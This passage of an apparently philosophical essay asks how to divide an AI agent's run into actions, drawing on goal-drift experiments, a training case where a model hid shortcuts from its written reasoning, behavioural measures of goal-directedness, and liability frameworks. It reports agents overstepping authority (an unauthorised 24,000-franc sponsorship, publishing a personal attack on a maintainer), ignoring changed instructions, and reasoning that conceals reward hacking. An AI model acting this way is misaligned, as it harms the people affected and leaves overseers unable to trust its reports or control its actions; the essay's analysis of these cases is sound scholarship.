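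Newer models drift much less under this kind of pressure. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the pressure test with models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Over 30 steps, all of them showed little or no drift, while GPT-4o mini drifted. The researchers then gave each newer model the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, and let it continue for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. The versions of Gemini and Claude that reason at length before acting usually identified the right goal but had trouble carrying it out. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently kept to the right goal.

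In a harder version, GPT-4o mini's record included 32 steps spent on a temporary goal, and only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten steps. But the results depended on the setting, and when the task was to order the queue in a hospital emergency room, most of the models recovered fully from a bad record. These models have all been superseded, so the figures are better evidence of how drift can happen than of how often it happens now.

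The inheritance test shows that a record of past conduct can steer a model away from an instruction that is still in its context. It doesn't show one agent changing its objective, because a different model takes over the record.

Arike and colleagues suspected that models drift by continuing patterns in their context. To test this, they replaced the model's earlier replies with meaningless strings. The more meaningless replies a context held, the worse the model performed afterwards. Filling the same space with one long message of repeated text reduced performance much less. They call the result suggestive, since most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant.

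If they are right, drift may not involve a new objective. An agent that keeps buying oil shares because its record is full of such purchases is more like a man who drives to his old office out of habit than one who has decided to change jobs. Aquinas would count a new act only if there were a new act of will, and a repeated pattern is poor evidence of that.

### Instructed changes and drift

"The objective changed" can mean that someone gave the agent a new goal or that the agent began to behave as if it had one, and either can happen without the other. In another of Menon and colleagues' tests, a model pursued profit for 15 steps. The researchers then rewrote its original instructions to call for lower emissions, without sending a message about the change. GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit.

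Those two models kept behaving as before when their assigned objective changed, whereas a drifting agent changes its behaviour while its assigned objective stays the same. Anyone who counts actions by objective therefore has to say whether they mean the assigned objective or the one the agent behaves as if it pursues. If the manager's request for a marketing list had had no effect and the agent had gone on correcting postcodes, it would be odd to say that it began a second act at step sixty, and better to say that it failed to begin one. The count should therefore depend on the objective the agent behaves as if it pursues, while the assigned objective should bear on whether the agent was authorised to do what it did.

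An instruction can also specify a change of objective in advance. Suppose the manager had written at the start, "Clean the database, and when you have finished, build a marketing list." Cleaning and listing would then be two stages of one plan, and under the rule drawn from Bratman they would belong to one larger action. When the second request arrives unexpectedly at step sixty, no such plan joins them, even though the log of tool calls could be identical in both cases.

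Sometimes an agent seems to drift from its objective when it has only misunderstood its instructions. Menon and colleagues compared a prompt saying that the model must use its entire budget, including shares it already held, with one that left this out. GPT-5-mini often fell short of the goal with the vaguer prompt and consistently met it with the clearer one. If an agent followed one reading of an ambiguous instruction throughout a run, its objective did not change.

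### Evidence from written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this reasoning may show when an objective changed. If the shop's agent wrote at step 47, "These addresses would make a good marketing list", an investigator might put the boundary there.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google accidentally applied a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts to a model's written reasoning during training. Shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving much faster than it was.

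The case concerns shortcuts rather than changes of objective, and the penalty was a mistake. Google cites the case as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning. But it shows that training can weaken the link between what a model writes and what it does, so if the shop's agent never mentions marketing, we can't conclude that it was only cleaning.

When Arike and colleagues asked models at the end of a run what goal they had been following, the answers matched the drift scores well. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which hardly drifted, never named the wrong goal, while GPT-4o mini named the wrong goal in a large majority of runs. But the models that inherited a drifting record often stated the right goal and then failed to act on it. An agent's stated purpose, like a person's, is useful evidence, but it shouldn't be decisive when the agent's conduct contradicts it. Arike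 and colleagues scored purchases and sales for this reason.

### Is behaviour enough?

On one view, having an intention is just behaving in the right pattern. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it will do. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) quantify this idea by measuring how much better than random guessing we can predict a system's choices if we assume it is pursuing a given goal, with whatever level of competence fits its choices best.

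In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), the highest possible score for a choice between two options. A mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that chooses at random scores 0. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the cheese's location.

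This measure gives the behavioural view a reason to divide a run. Suppose a mouse goes to the cheese in its first ten trials and avoids it in the next ten. Over all twenty trials it goes to the cheese half the time, so it scores 0, like a mouse with no goal. If we divide the trials in the middle, it scores 0.69 in each half. The boundary belongs where two goals predict the behaviour much better than one does, and not just slightly better, because we could fit any sequence perfectly by giving the mouse a new goal at every trial.

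This approach divides the shop's run at step sixty whether or not the manager sent a message. It also handles gradual drift, because dividing the run can improve prediction a lot even when several nearby boundaries would do equally well.

The usual objection is that the standard attributes intentions to too many systems. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their behavioural definition may apply to a very broad range of systems, and say that it suits a system better the more that system resembles a rational agent. A defender can accept this, since attributing a simple goal to a thermostat does no harm. But predicting a system's behaviour well doesn't show that the system deserves blame. The behavioural view works best as an account of where objectives change, and we need something more to determine whether any moral act took place.

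### Shared plans as the unit

In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) proposes to find the unit of action in the plan that connects the user with the system. To decide who should pay when an AI agent causes harm, Yao thinks courts should look in the log for the point where the run departed from what the user authorised. Yao doesn't expect them to succeed by searching for a decision inside a neural network. Yao draws on Bratman's account of plans, but doesn't claim that an AI system truly shares a plan with anyone, only that it behaves enough like a partner for people to rely on it as one.

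Yao classifies each stage of a run rather than the incident as a whole. In one reported case, an operator let a coding agent find bugs, propose changes to software and write blog posts. After a maintainer rejected its contribution, the agent wrote a personal attack on the maintainer and published it. Yao distinguishes three stages: the delegation, which was lawful; the writing of the attack, which no instruction supported; and the publication of the attack without review.

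To classify a harmful step, a court would ask whether a chain of declared subgoals or tool calls connects it, as a means, to the user's objective. If no such chain exists, or if the agent pursues a new final aim that it never put to the user, the agent has substituted its own objective. In another case, a user asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos, and the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Yao treats the sponsorship as an unauthorised means within the original undertaking because it was a way of getting the user to Davos.

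The shop's agent could go wrong in either way. If it uploads every customer record to an outside website that checks addresses, it has used an unauthorised means of cleaning the database. If it starts a marketing list that nobody requested, it has substituted an objective. Yao compares the second departure to an employee's "frolic", in which the employee abandons the job for his own purposes and the employer is no longer liable. The developer would then be liable instead of the user. Similarly, the master in Aquinas's example isn't to blame for his servant's ill will, though Aquinas could blame the servant.

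This is the most practical of the three views, because it uses records that already exist and explains why a boundary matters to the people involved. Its first weakness is that the result depends on how broadly the user stated the objective. If the manager had written "Get more value out of our customer data", an unrequested marketing list would have been a means to that end. Its second weakness is that the chain may rest on subgoals the agent declared, and Google's accident shows that what a model writes can omit what matters. Yao anticipates part of this problem and proposes that courts hold missing or self-serving logs against whoever controlled the logging. That protects the victim, but it doesn't show where the objective changed.

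### Can a language model choose?

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, would reject the question of how many moral acts the agent performed, because on this view it performed none. Keshet holds that responsibility requires an agent that can make commitments and take its actions as its own, which in turn requires states that mean something to the agent itself. A thermometer reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people read it that way, and if the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned but hasn't made a mistake. Keshet thinks a language model's outputs also get their meaning from people.

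Running a model again may give a different answer, because at each point the model computes a probability for every possible next token and the software draws one. Keshet argues that this randomness isn't choice, since an action is free when it belongs to the agent who does it, not when nobody could have predicted it. Keshet also thinks that models that write out several lines of reasoning and pick one are still selecting statistically, not weighing reasons.

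Keshet is right that randomness isn't choice, which is another reason not to count a moral act at each step. The rest of the argument is weaker. Keshet says models are trained to predict human text and sampled from only afterwards, but the training run at Google penalised a model for text it had written itself. That alone doesn't show that the model's states mean anything to it. A bigger problem is that Keshet allows that meaningful states may be physical, as they presumably are in human brains, so describing a model's workings as statistical can't rule such states out. Keshet also needs to show what brains have that these models lack. The appeal to contact with the world through the senses is harder to apply to models that process images and sound, as Keshet partly concedes.

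Keshet's view is compatible with much of the behavioural view. An engineer can say that the agent's objective changed at step sixty, and use this to predict what the agent will do or to stop it, without holding the agent responsible for anything. Yao's proposal doesn't require the machine to be responsible either, since it divides liability among people and companies.

If Keshet is right, only human acts are left to count for moral judgement. The manager performed two, by asking for a clean database and then for a marketing list, and we can judge the second request without condemning the first. If the agent instead drifted into making the list without being asked, no one acted at step sixty, so the acts to judge are earlier ones, such as giving the agent access to every customer's address or leaving it to run overnight with no one checking it.
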